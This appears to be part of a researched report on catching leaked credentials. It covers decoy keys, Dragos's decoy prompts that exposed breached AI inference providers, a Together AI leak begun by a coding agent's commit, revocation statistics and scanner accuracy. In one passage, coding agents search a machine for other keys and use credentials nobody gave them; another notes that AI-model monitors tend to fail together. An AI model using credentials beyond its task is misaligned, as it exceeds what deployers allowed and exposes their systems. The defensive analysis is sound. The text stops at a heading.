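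The links had been public for over two months and included Hugging Face access keys. Hugging Face confirmed that it had revoked those keys in July and that the material matched its own evidence, but it had not known about these links. The researchers therefore added to public knowledge of the incident but did not help detect or stop it. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the keys could have remained public and usable throughout that time.

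Hugging Face's success is also weak evidence that other victims would notice an agent in their systems, because the company had sophisticated monitoring and the agents carried out many thousands of actions. The organisations that Anthropic contacted after its own test incidents had noticed nothing.

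## Planting decoy credentials to learn of a leak

A decoy credential, also called a canary token, looks like an ordinary key but opens nothing of value, and it raises an alert when somebody tries to use it. The alert can reveal a theft that a scanner would miss. A scanner can find a password in a public file, but it can't show whether a thief has already read the file, and it can't search private places it has no access to.

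### How a decoy raises an alert

AWS keys make good decoys because thieves want them and AWS keeps logs of how people use them. A typical setup works like this:

1. The defender opens an AWS account with nothing in it and creates a key.
2. The defender puts the key in one place, such as a settings file, and writes down which key went where.
3. A thief copies the file and sends AWS a request with the key.
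4. AWS logs the request, including the time and the sender's network address.
5. A program that watches the log looks up the key and tells the defender which file the thief has read.

The decoy keys in hrbrmstr's experiment, described earlier, worked in much the same way. hrbrmstr reports that six machines rented from Google's cloud stole 53 of them over six days. Before this, the fake machines had mostly recorded background traffic, which hrbrmstr considers increasingly useless. A visitor who takes a key and tries it has shown a clear intention, which is hard to infer from a visit to a web server alone.

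False alarms are rare because nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy and nobody is likely to guess one. An AWS key's identifier has 16 characters after its prefix, which allows about 8 × 10²⁴ combinations, and a request also requires the matching secret. An alert therefore almost always means that a person or program got the key from where the defender put it, or from a copy.

The alert comes late, though. Suppose an agent publishes a settings file that contains five real keys and one decoy. The defender learns of the mistake only when a thief tries the decoy, and by then the thief has the real keys too. If the thief tries all six in random order, the chance that the decoy comes first is only one in six. The alert is still useful because the defender now knows which file leaked and can revoke the five real keys.

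If no alert comes, the file may still have leaked. Let p be the probability, before considering the decoy, that someone has stolen the file, and let q be the probability that a thief would have tried the decoy by now. After a period of silence, the probability of a theft is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose the prior probability of a theft, p, is 10%, and the chance that a thief would try the decoy, q, is 50%. If nobody has used the decoy, the probability of a theft falls to about 5%. If q is 10%, it falls only to about 9%. The deployer rarely has a good estimate of q. A thief who wants customer records may ignore the keys, and a careful one may recognise a decoy and leave it alone.

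### Where to plant decoys, and how many

A deployer can start by planting decoys in places that its agents might expose by mistake, such as settings files, private repositories and build logs. AI gateways, programs that pass requests to several AI companies, are also good places for decoys. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* points out that one gateway can hold the keys for every company it connects to. A thief who broke in would probably take a decoy stored among those keys.

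Decoys can also go into prompts. An agent sends much of what it reads to the company that runs its model, and the deployer can't see what happens to the text there. If someone steals a prompt from that company's servers and tries to use the decoy credential in it, the deployer finds out. Any customer can do this, which makes decoys one of the few ways an outsider can detect a leak from another company's private systems.

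Each decoy should be in only one place. If the same key is in a repository and a build log, an alert doesn't show which of the two leaked.

More decoys improve the odds of an early warning. With five decoys and five real keys, a thief who tries them in random order has a 50% chance of trying a decoy first. The timing of decoys sent in prompts also matters, because a thief may copy traffic only some of the time. Suppose a thief copies all traffic for one random hour a day and tries every key in it. A deployer who sends one decoy a day, at a random time, has a 72% chance of catching the thief within 30 days. Sending one every hour would catch the thief on the first day.

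The main drawback of having many decoys is upkeep. A decoy key for a service the company stopped using two years ago may make a thief suspicious or confuse the company's own staff. Tracebit, which sells decoys, has its customers deploy them through the same code that sets up their cloud systems, so that the decoys change as the systems do.

### Keeping the deployer's own software away from them

Some kinds of decoy are easier to set off by accident than others:

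| Decoy | What raises the alert | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| AWS key | A request to AWS | A scanner's validity check, or an agent looking for a key that works |
| Web link | Opening the link | Security software, or a chat program that previews links |
| Hostname (a server's name) | Looking up its address | Software that checks every name it finds in a text |
| Password for a test server | An attempt to log in | An agent trying passwords it has found |

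Validity checks are a problem because they send the credential to its issuer. A deployer can exempt the decoys from these checks but still let the scanner search for them, so that it detects when an agent copies one into a new file.

A coding agent whose request to AWS fails may search the machine for another key and try whatever it finds, including a decoy. Telling the agent which keys are fake is risky because its instructions are often in the same project folder, where a thief could read them too. It is safer to store the decoy under a name that no task would call for.

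Labelling alerts that come from the deployer's own network addresses is better than ignoring them, because an attacker may have manipulated an agent into using the key. Even without an attacker, an alert caused by an agent can be useful because it shows that the agent will use credentials nobody gave it for the task. The deployer can use each decoy once on purpose to check that the alert works and reaches someone who will read it.

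### Dragos's two million prompts

In November 2026 the industrial security company Dragos published a large test of what happens to prompts after customers send them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the company put decoys in two million prompts and found breaches at three inference providers, companies that run AI models for other people. Many customers reach these providers through a router such as OpenRouter, which accepts requests in one place and passes them on to a pool of providers.

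Dragos sent the prompts from July to November. Each one contained its own decoys. According to Cornelißen's *Dragos* (2026), these included AWS keys, hostnames, links and passwords that existed nowhere else. The AWS keys belonged to empty accounts with full logging. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains that Dragos could trace each use of a decoy to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

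When someone uses a decoy credential, it shows which prompt the credential came from but not where they read it, since every system on the route sees the whole text. Dragos therefore also mapped the routes. Its requests included a link to an image on its own server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address. It also sent slightly faulty requests, which made each router wrap the next system's error message in its own, so the final message showed the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

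None of the three breached providers knew about the theft until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, Dragos had sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys during a few short periods in late October, each in a single request. The attacker stole all of those requests, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. This is a reasonable reading, though the provider has not publicly confirmed it.

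The attackers tried some keys within hours. They listed stored files, searched for more passwords, and tried to turn on AI models and add their own users so they could get back in later. They made tens of thousands of AWS calls with the stolen keys. Secrets that Dragos had sent to two different providers turned up together on one rented server, so the same attacker had probably broken into both. A defender could not have learned this much from a real key without letting the attacker do real damage.

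The attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers were handling those alongside the test prompts (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

In two of the breaches, Dragos had marked some of the stolen requests for Zero Data Retention (ZDR), a setting under which a provider doesn't routinely store a prompt after processing it. Moore commented that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." ZDR can't protect a prompt from someone who copies it on arrival.

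The count of three is a minimum, because a decoy can't reveal a thief who never tries it. Dividing it by the two million prompts wouldn't give a meaningful leak rate, since one breached provider can leak any number of prompts.

### Leaks without a break-in

Some of Dragos's decoy credentials triggered alerts even though nobody had broken into anything. One marketplace sends customers' requests to whichever reseller offers the lowest price, and some resellers recorded and read the prompts. One person in France manually tried to log in to Dragos's servers with the passwords from two prompts.

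Alerts from links were harder to interpret. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those sent with a setting against data collection or retention. Software may open a link without anyone supervising it. On 24 November the Chinese AI company MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). In the requests it checked, MiniMax found no sign that prompts or responses had reached anyone else.

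One link gave Dragos better evidence. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent the prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had revealed only the link's first eight characters in its dealings with the provider, so the full link must have come from a stored copy. KBY Technologies takes this to mean that the whole prompt was stored, but the link could also have come from a security log that held nothing else from the prompt. Staff investigating Dragos's complaint might well have posted it for colleagues to look at.

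An attempt to log in with a stolen key is much stronger evidence of bad intent than an opened link, so a deployer who plants both should treat the alerts differently.

### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

OpenRouter announced its response on 22 November, three days after Dragos published. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers from its platform, notified all customers who might be affected, and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is a provider's entry point for a particular model). The researchers had flagged some of the providers involved, and OpenRouter added other endpoints as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of breached systems. The findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself.

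A router, unlike Dragos, can stop sending business to a provider. OpenRouter is adapting the decoy tests to run continuously, and it requires assurances and validation before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status. Regular tests would be an improvement, since a provider that passes in November could be breached in December.

As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. Dragos has not named the three it found to be breached either, so the two groups may not be the same. Someone who buys directly from a removed provider can't tell from the announcement that their provider had a problem.

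OpenRouter linked to public notices from three companies, which give some independent support for the study. The provider Phala reported that an attacker had taken over a server that was running without its full protections. Cornelißen gives the affected period as 21 October to 8 November. Novita, another provider, had mistakenly passed some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax's own service. The third notice, from Together AI, concerned an incident that began with an agent's mistake.

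### The Together AI leak

Together AI, which runs open models for paying customers, notified them in *Security event* (2026) of an incident involving some of the prompts they had submitted in June and July. The company had kept samples of the prompts, with authorisation, in a private Hugging Face repository for software testing. Most came from 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July.

Together was also developing xorl, a public project on GitHub. While working on it, an AI coding agent committed a credential that opened the private repository. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that Together's automated scanning detected the credential and that the commit was then reverted. But an outsider had already obtained the credential and used it to download the samples. The outsider searched the samples for credentials to other services and tested whether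 they still worked. Five of the tested credentials were decoys that Dragos had planted.

The public accounts leave out the most important interval, which is how long the credential worked. Faisal and Cornelißen's summary also omit the date of the commit. The decoys only loosely limit the timing. Dragos began sending prompts in July and Together disclosed the incident on 21 November, so the outsider tested the decoys between those dates. The credential could have been public for minutes or for weeks. It is also unclear when anyone revoked it, since reverting the commit would not have done so.

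Several safeguards could have stopped the harm before the decoys played any part:

| Step | What could have stopped the harm | What the decoys added |
|---|---|---|
| Together stores samples of prompts | Not keeping them, or removing credentials first | Nothing yet, though the decoys were now among the samples |
| The agent works with a credential that opens the samples | A credential limited to the agent's task | Nothing |
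| The agent commits the credential | A scan before the commit, or a block by GitHub | Nothing |
| The credential is public | A scan followed by immediate revocation | Nothing |
| The outsider downloads the samples | An alert about an unusual download | Nothing, because copying a decoy doesn't set it off |
| The outsider tests the credentials found in the samples | Revocation of the real ones by their owners or issuers | Evidence that someone had the samples and was trying the keys in them |

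Two of these safeguards belong to third parties. GitHub's push protection could have blocked the commit if it recognised the credential and nobody overrode the block. Hugging Face, which issued the credential, could have cancelled it if someone had reported the leak in time. Together's own scan found the credential, so this isn't a case of an outside monitor catching an agent's mistake that the deployer had missed.

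The decoys revealed the theft, which a company could easily miss if it found a credential in a public repository and reverted the commit. Dragos's alerts would have exposed the download, although Faisal doesn't explain how Together learned of it. If Together is one of the three breached providers, which Dragos has not said, it knew about the leaked credential but didn't learn of the theft until Dragos got in touch.

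The alerts also showed that the thief was looking for keys. Any Together customer whose prompt was in the samples should therefore assume that the thief found and tried any working key in it, and should replace that key. The decoys can't show how many real keys the thief found, which Together was still reviewing when it disclosed the incident.

Luck played a large part in this. The samples contained decoys only because Dragos happened to be sending prompts to the same service on days when Together was collecting them. If the agent had exposed a store of older prompts, the thief could have tried every key in it without alerting anybody.

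Together has since begun moving to credentials that have narrower powers or expire quickly, and to access without stored keys where services support it. It also checks all pull requests for credentials, has made zero retention the default for new accounts, and has updated its rules for using coding agents. Narrower credentials probably help most, because they limit the damage from leaks that no scanner catches. In a public project like xorl, a credential in a pull request is already public by the time it is checked. The new retention default doesn't cover older accounts, so customers who have them should check their setting.

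The list doesn't include decoys. A few decoy keys stored among the samples in the private repository would probably have alerted Together directly, since this thief was testing the keys found there.

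## Measuring what the backstop misses

Monitoring services publish counts of the errors they catch. Those counts can grow even while the share of errors caught shrinks, so judging a backstop also requires an estimate of what it missed. Misses are hard to count because unnoticed errors go unrecorded. For leaked credentials, researchers can estimate misses by searching old public files for keys, long after every safeguard has had time to act, and testing which ones still work.

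### Half a million working credentials

Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports the largest search of this kind described here and is the source of the half-million figure given at the start. The company scanned The Stack v3, a copy of 224 million public GitHub repositories compiled to train language models. The copy contains about 58 billion files and was finished on 7 August 2025. In late July 2026, Truffle tested each candidate credential with the service that had issued it, and 543,699 still worked. These working credentials appeared in 1.1 million places.

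Truffle gives their median age as 784 days. One in ten was more than 6.3 years old, and the oldest was in a file last changed in 2009.

The median credential age of 784 days is probably too low. Truffle says it measured each age up to the day of the test, but 63% of the credentials date from before 29 February 2024, 879 days before the test, so the median must be more than 879 days. The figures are consistent if the ages were instead measured up to the day the copy was finished, almost a year before the test. In that case, the median credential was a little over three years old when Truffle tested it.

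Truffle grouped the credentials by the protection GitHub offered public repositories when each one leaked:

| Date of leak | Protection at the time | Still working in July 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 28 February 2023 | No free alerts for all public repositories | 245,959 | 45.2% |
| February 2023 to February 2024 | Free alerts, and later free push protection, for those who switched them on | 97,897 | 18.0% |
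| From 29 February 2024 | Push protection on by default | 199,843 | 36.8% |

After the block became the default, many credentials still leaked because it doesn't recognise them. Of all the working credentials, 51.8% had a form that a public repository with default settings accepts. These include 51,067 connection strings for MongoDB, a widely used database, and 33,343 Google API keys, some of which are meant to be public. The largest group, 69,041 credentials for Google Cloud service accounts, is a type that GitHub does block.

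Push protection seems to work fairly well for the types of credentials it recognises. Truffle found that it roughly halved the rate at which these credentials reach public code, and *GitHub 公開 リポジトリで54万3,699件の有効な認証情報が露出* (三村, 2026) gives the reduction as 53%. This compares the periods before and after the change, so other factors could have contributed, such as issuers cancelling more keys. But GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2025* (2025) found that leaks of some keys fell under push protection while leaks of MongoDB and MySQL credentials did not, as we would expect if push protection caused the fall.

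Halving the leaks of recognised types reduces total leaks by less than half, because other types still get through. If half of all leaks would otherwise be of recognised types, a block that stops 53% of those stops about 27% of the total.

### What the study could not count

The 51.8% is a share of the credentials that still worked in July 2026. Truffle's count excludes already-revoked credentials, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all leaks that GitHub fails to block.

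Suppose 1,000 credentials leak, and GitHub recognises 700 of them. GitHub reports many of these to their issuers. If 64% of the 700 are eventually revoked, 252 still work. If owners revoke only 10% of the 300 that GitHub doesn't recognise, another 270 still work. A researcher who later tested all 1,000 would find that 52% of the working credentials had an unrecognised form, compared with 30% of all those leaked.

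There is also a bias in the other direction, because Truffle counted only credentials it could test. That excludes plain passwords, which GitHub doesn't block by default. GitGuardian, which counts secrets whether or not they work, found about 45% of its 2025 total with generic detectors, which search for credentials not tied to a particular service. Its categories differ from GitHub's, so the comparison is rough.

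The dates are uncertain too. Truffle had no commit history, so it treated the day a file last changed as the day its credential leaked. Truffle points out that if someone edited the file after the leak, this understates the credential's age. For the 199,843 credentials in the last group, though, the same error makes the backstop look worse. A key that leaked in 2021, in a file last edited in 2025, would count as a failure of a block that didn't exist when the key leaked. Truffle limits the error by using the earliest date among all copies of a credential.

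The missing history also makes the total too low. The Stack v3 holds only the main branch of each project as it stood on the day it was copied, so it leaves out any key that a developer had overwritten but not revoked. *Leaked and Still Live*, Truffle Security's study of the code hosts GitLab and Bitbucket, found this mistake in 33% of the repositories with working secrets.

Truffle did not separate agents' mistakes from people's, and most of the credentials leaked before coding agents were in wide use. As 三村 notes, the study also can't show how many of the credentials were stolen or misused.

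### How often leaked keys get revoked

Several studies have followed leaked credentials over time. In one of them, reported in Leon's *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, Truffle watched GitHub's public event feed in the autumn of 2023, collected 10,000 working secrets as they leaked, and tested each one daily for 31 days. At the end, 74% still worked, though a month of data can't show that they were never revoked. Most of the revocations came in the first three days. More than half of the keys that developers removed from GitHub still worked.

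| Credentials followed | Still working | When tested |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 on GitHub, autumn 2023 (Leon) | 74% | After 31 days |
| More than 22,000 on GitLab and Bitbucket, autumn 2025 (Truffle Security) | 80.9% | After about six months |
| Valid when found in 2025 (GitGuardian) | 77% | January 2026 |
| Valid when found in 2022 (GitGuardian) | 64% | January 2026 |

Nearly 70% of the keys in GitGuardian's 2022 group still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% still worked a year later, so only about one in twelve of the working keys stopped working during that year. At that pace, half of the remaining keys would still work after nearly eight more years.

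All these samples include only credentials that still worked when the researchers first checked them. If an issuer cancelled a key within seconds, it probably never entered the sample. The figures therefore cover only leaks that got no fast automatic response, and they understate how many leaks get fixed overall.

Truffle's large study reports that the density of working credentials has never been higher, with 11.62 per million files last changed in 2025 compared with 9.54 for 2022. But the newer credentials have had less time to be revoked. Dividing each density by the share of that year's leaked credentials that GitGuardian found still working gives about 15 leaks per million files in both years. This correction is crude because the two companies' samples differ, but it casts doubt on the rise.

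Credentials often stay active even after their owners are told about the leak. Truffle reported the credentials it found on GitLab and Bitbucket to users and issuers, and four in five still worked six months later. AWS keys were about four times as likely to be revoked if they were on GitHub than if they were on the other two hosts, which Truffle attributes to GitHub's arrangement for sending them to the issuer.

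Even a prompt response can be incomplete. In May 2026 Brian Krebs reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had exposed credentials in a public repository. The repository was offline within hours. But *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported*, another account from Truffle, reports that a key with write access to the agency's entire GitHub organisation still worked two days later. Replacing all the exposed credentials required more than ten procedures involving at least six suppliers. A study that recorded only whether someone responded would have counted this as a success on the first day.

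Most of this evidence comes from two companies that sell secret scanning. GitGuardian repeated its 64% figure in an announcement for a monitoring product, and Truffle recommends its own scanner in its account of the CISA leak. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, a 2026 paper on how agents handle credentials, calls GitGuardian's yearly total "a vendor measurement, not a census", because the number depends on what the company's detectors cover and how it removes duplicates. The persistence figures are harder to inflate because they depend on whether the issuer still accepts a key.

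University researchers also found long exposures. For *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about ten million websites with Truffle's free scanner and verified 1,748 working credentials, which had been public for 12 months on average. After the team emailed the sites' owners, about half of the credentials disappeared from the sites within two weeks, although taking a key off a page doesn't revoke it. That is still a much better response than Truffle got, perhaps because a live website is more likely than an old repository to have someone looking after it.

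### Estimating the share of harm averted

A deployer can combine these measurements in a simple formula:

share of harm averted = share visible × share recognised given visible × share acted on × share acted on in time

Each share is a fraction of the errors that remain after the previous step. "Share acted on" is the share of recognised errors that lead to a response that would stop the harm, such as revoking the key. "In time" means before anyone has misused what leaked.

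The table below uses invented but plausible inputs for an agent whose only errors are credential leaks, half of them in public places. The second and third columns differ only in the response.

| | Owner gets an email | Issuer revokes automatically | Issuer revokes automatically, and the agent holds mostly recognisable keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Recognised | 50% | 50% | 90% |
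| Acted on | 25% | 95% | 95% |
| In time | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| **Harm averted** | **3%** | **21%** | **38%** |

The 25% is close to the share of keys revoked within a month in Leon's study. The figures for acting in time come from the earlier revocation model, in which the median time to misuse is one hour. Revoking a key after an hour is therefore in time in 50% of cases, and revoking it after ten minutes is in time in about 90%.

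In the middle column, responding perfectly to every alarm could raise the result only from 21% to 25%, because three-quarters of the leaks never trigger one. Choosing issuers whose keys scanners recognise helps more, and the deployer can do this alone. After that, the largest loss comes from leaks that no outsider can see.

The visible share is the hardest of the four to estimate, since outsiders have no data on what they can't see. Data from GitGuardian's customers gives some idea. In 2025, 28% of their incidents occurred entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack, and only 4% occurred both inside and outside them. A monitor can also miss public leaks if it looks in the wrong place. Demir and colleagues found that most of the credentials on websites got there while software was being built or deployed, so scanning the source code would have missed them.

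Truffle has some evidence on how soon after publication someone tries a leaked key. It posted decoy AWS keys in public repositories on three hosts. The key on GitHub received 43 attempts in the first hour, the one on GitLab received two, and nobody tried the one on Bitbucket for 48 hours. Some of these attempts probably came from security companies' scanners checking whether the key worked, so they don't show how quickly a thief would have tried it. The differences between hosts suggest that the time available depends heavily on where the agent publishes.

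The shares should also be weighted by harm. eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026) reports on another of Truffle's tests, in which 9,308 of 10,616 complete AWS key pairs still worked. Of the working keys, 768 gave full administrative control of companies' cloud accounts. A scanner that missed only those 768 would detect 92% of the working keys but still miss most of the possible damage.

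An outsider who finds a leak may not know how serious it is. When GitGuardian reported a set of leaked publishing tokens to PyPI, it had linked them to 16 packages. PyPI found from its own records that 62 of the tokens still worked and together gave access to 125 projects.

Like the revocation model, the formula leaves out the benefit of stopping further theft after the first misuse. It can also give misleading results if its inputs come from different kinds of leak. For example, credentials that scanners recognise are more likely to have an issuer that revokes them, so an average revocation rate for all leaks would be too low for the recognised ones. Separate calculations for the agent's main types of credential would avoid this.

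### Testing with planted credentials

A deployer can measure some of the inputs itself instead of taking them all from other people's studies. It can create disposable credentials that give access to nothing of value, have the agent publish them in a test project by each route it normally uses, and record which ones the host blocked, who received an alert, and when each credential stopped working.

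If the backstop catches all of 30 independent test leaks, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) compared three scanners and found that each tended to catch either all the keys of a given type or none, so 30 keys of one type don't count as 30 independent tests. Mishra therefore treated 400 sample keys of ten types as ten observations, and found no significant difference in how much the scanners caught. The results also depended on how the test set was built. The best test set for a deployer resembles its own agent's work, with the same kinds of keys in the same kinds of files.

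Planted keys can only test for leaks that the deployer thought of. To estimate how many real leaks escaped notice, it can use capture-recapture, a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. Suppose one scanner finds 600 secrets in a company's repositories and another finds 500, with 400 secrets on both lists. The second scanner found two-thirds of what the first one found. If it also finds two-thirds of everything else, its 500 finds imply a total of 750:

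N = (600 × 500) / 400 = 750

The two scanners found 700 different secrets between them, so the estimate is that both missed 50.

This works only if finding a secret with one scanner makes it no more or less likely that the other will find it. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which applies the method to agents' logs, identifies dependence between the lists as the method's known weakness, and the lists alone can't show whether they are dependent. Two scanners that use similar patterns will agree more often than independent ones would, which makes the estimate too low. In the example, there could be 300 more secrets that neither scanner can recognise, for a total of 1,000, and the two lists would be the same. With similar scanners, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

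### When layers miss the same errors

The same problem affects the common claim that layers multiply. Suppose an agent's own check misses 5% of the secrets it handles and the host's scanner misses half. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%

But the secrets that reach the host are the ones the agent failed to notice, and these may be unusually hard to spot. If the host misses 90% of them, the share is

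0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%

In that case, the host's scanner has removed only a tenth of the leaks that the agent's check let through.

Testing the host's scanner on ordinary secrets wouldn't reveal the difference, because the scanner would miss half of them in both cases. A scanner that misses 90% of the secrets the agent misses and 48% of the rest still misses 50% overall. A deployer needs to know the host's miss rate on the secrets the agent misses, and can measure it by leaving the agent's check on during a test and counting how many of the secrets that get through are also missed by the host.

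Adding layers makes the assumption of independence matter more. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they always fail on the same ones.

Layers that work in different ways seem less likely to fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested combinations of checks on harmful agent actions. A set of fixed rules and an AI model together missed 1.3%, about what we would expect if their misses were independent. Two AI models together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence. These were written test cases and nobody was trying to evade the checks, so the exact rates may not carry over to leaked credentials. Still, the result suggests that combining an agent's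 judgement with a host's fixed patterns works better than having two AI models read the same file.

Different methods can still miss the same errors. In the PixelLeak case, the agents didn't treat the screenshots as confidential and the hosts' scanners couldn't read them, so more text scanners would have missed them too. New services create another gap, because a scanner can't look for a key format until someone has added it. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2025 and cites them as an example of protection lagging behind a new provider. Anyone who disguises a credential can also defeat pattern matching.

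### Checking less because a backstop exists

A backstop can also make people less careful. A developer who expects GitHub to catch any leaked key may stop reading the agent's changes before a push. In the example above, if failures are independent, the host's scanner cuts the leaks from 5% to 2.5%. If the deployer's own checks then start missing 10%, the total returns to 5%. If the host misses 90% of what reaches it, a rise in the deployer's miss rate from 5% to about 5.6% is enough to cancel the scanner's benefit.

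Some evidence suggests that people take less care when they feel protected. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones, and suggests that developers are less careful when they think outsiders can't see their work. But internal repositories may also be larger and connect to more services, which would produce a gap even if developers were equally careful with both. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* cites a finding that developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but were more confident it was secure. Neither result measures how people respond to a host's scanner, so the size of that effect is unknown.

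Deployers can check their own records for signs that developers are relying on the host to catch secrets. Each time the host blocks a push, an earlier check has failed, so the number of blocks per 1,000 pushes roughly measures how often those checks fail. If that rate rises after the company enables push protection for everyone or drops a review step, developers may be relying on the host more. A new model can also change the rate, so it makes sense to start a new baseline whenever the agent changes. The leak rate GitGuardian measured for commits made with Claude Code fell from 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August 2025 to 13 in December, about the same as for people's commits.

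## Keeping false alarms and wrong revocations affordable

A scanner's operator can usually reduce misses by flagging more strings, but then more of the alarms will be false. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. An alert takes someone a few minutes to read. A blocked upload stops a developer's work, or leaves an agent waiting overnight for a person to answer. A revoked key can bring down a running service, and the people who lose access may have had nothing to do with the leak.

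Too many alerts can ruin a monitoring system, even if each one seems minor. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) cites a warning that a high share of false alarms can make people stop using a tool, so that they miss every leak.

Wrong revocations should be rarer than false alerts, because an issuer can only cancel a key that exists. If GitHub reports a build number as a token, the issuer finds no match in its records and revokes nothing. Wrong revocations involve real keys, such as those published on purpose or never leaked.

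### Why rare leaks produce many false alarms

Suppose a scanner checks a million commits, and 1.5% of them contain a secret, which is GitGuardian's figure for public commits in 2025. The scanner flags 90% of the commits that contain a secret (its recall) and 1% of those that don't.

| | Commits | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a secret | 15,000 | 13,500 |
| Harmless | 985,000 | 9,850 |

The scanner's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is 13,500 / 23,350, or about 58%. The other 9,850 alarms are false, even though the scanner flags only 1% of harmless commits, because there are about 66 harmless commits for every one with a secret. Reading the false alarms at three minutes each would take about 490 hours.

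Precision also depends on how common secrets are. In 2023 GitGuardian found at least one secret in 7 of every 1,000 commits, and at that rate the same scanner's precision would be only 39%. Dividing the 28.65 million new secrets GitGuardian found in 2025 by that year's 1.94 billion public commits also gives 1.5%, but some commits contain several secrets, so 1.5% may be a little high as a share of commits.

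If a company switched to an agent that put secrets in 3.2% of its commits, the scanner's precision would rise to 75%. A team that tracked only precision might think its scanner had improved, when its agent was leaking more secrets.

To reach 90% precision at the original rate, the scanner could flag only about one in 650 harmless commits. Even that might be too many for someone who monitors all public code. A 1% error rate across 2025's public commits would have produced about 19 million false alarms, more than seven times the 2.5 million email alerts GitGuardian sent that year.

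Blocking uploads can be worthwhile even with many false alarms. If the host blocked every flagged commit, it would prevent 13,500 leaks. If each false block wasted ten minutes, developers would lose about 1,640 hours, or about seven minutes per leak prevented. The bigger danger is that people, or their agents, get used to overriding blocks without reading them.

### What a validity check adds

Asking the issuer whether a key works removes many false alarms, but only for types of credential that the issuer can check. Suppose that two-thirds of the flagged secrets and half of the false alarms are of those types, and that all the checkable secrets still work:

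| Result of the check | Real secrets | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key works | 9,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Issuer rejects the key | 0 | 4,925 | – |
| No check available | 4,500 | 4,925 | 48% |

A team that acts only on confirmed keys wastes almost no time, but its recall falls from 90% to 60%. The remaining alarms, mostly passwords and database logins, are harder to judge than the original set because the easy cases have been removed.

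A working key may also be harmless, since some keys are public on purpose. GitGuardian identifies two further questions: whose key it is and how much damage it could do. A cloud key in an employee's personal repository may open the employer's account or the employee's own. A key committed by a stranger may look irrelevant until someone notices that the surrounding code mentions one of the company's internal services.

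GitGuardian now uses two AI agents that answer these questions for its customers and show their reasoning. The analysis can take up to a day, and a person still closes every case. The results can help a team decide which alerts to read first, but they arrive too late to help it decide whether to revoke a key.

### Measured performance of scanners

Basak and colleagues tested nine tools on SecretBench, a collection of 818 public GitHub repositories. Researchers had examined 97,479 candidate strings from these repositories by hand and judged 15,084 of them to be real secrets. None of the tools combined high precision with high recall, as results for five of them show:

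| Tool | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 167,046 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | Under 1% | 67% |

Recall here means finding a secret at least once in its repository. GitHub's scanner searched for specific key formats, so it raised few alarms and missed most secrets.

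Many of the false alarms came from loose patterns. TruffleHog flagged "add-a-file-using-the-", part of a link to GitLab's manual, as a GitLab token because it had the right length and the word "gitlab" was nearby. Avoiding false alarms can make a tool miss real secrets. To avoid them, ggshield skipped HTML files, although HTML was among the five file types with the most real secrets.

The precision figures are probably too low, because the study counted an alert as false if it didn't match a known secret in SecretBench. SecretBench's candidates came from 761 regular expressions, so if a tool found a real secret that none of them matched, the study would have counted it as a false alarm. The tools have also changed since 2023, so the results are better evidence of the trade-off than of which scanner to choose today.

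TruffleHog did even worse in another test. For *Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), security specialists reviewed 2,000 TruffleHog findings, chosen at random from copies of public repositories. Fewer than 3.4% were real leaks. Most of the rest were placeholders, default values, debugging information or repetitive strings.

Results can vary greatly with the test data. Gitleaks had a recall of 88% on SecretBench, but *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) reports a recall of only 24% on another collection, CredData. Differences in version or settings may explain part of the gap.

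### Detection with language models

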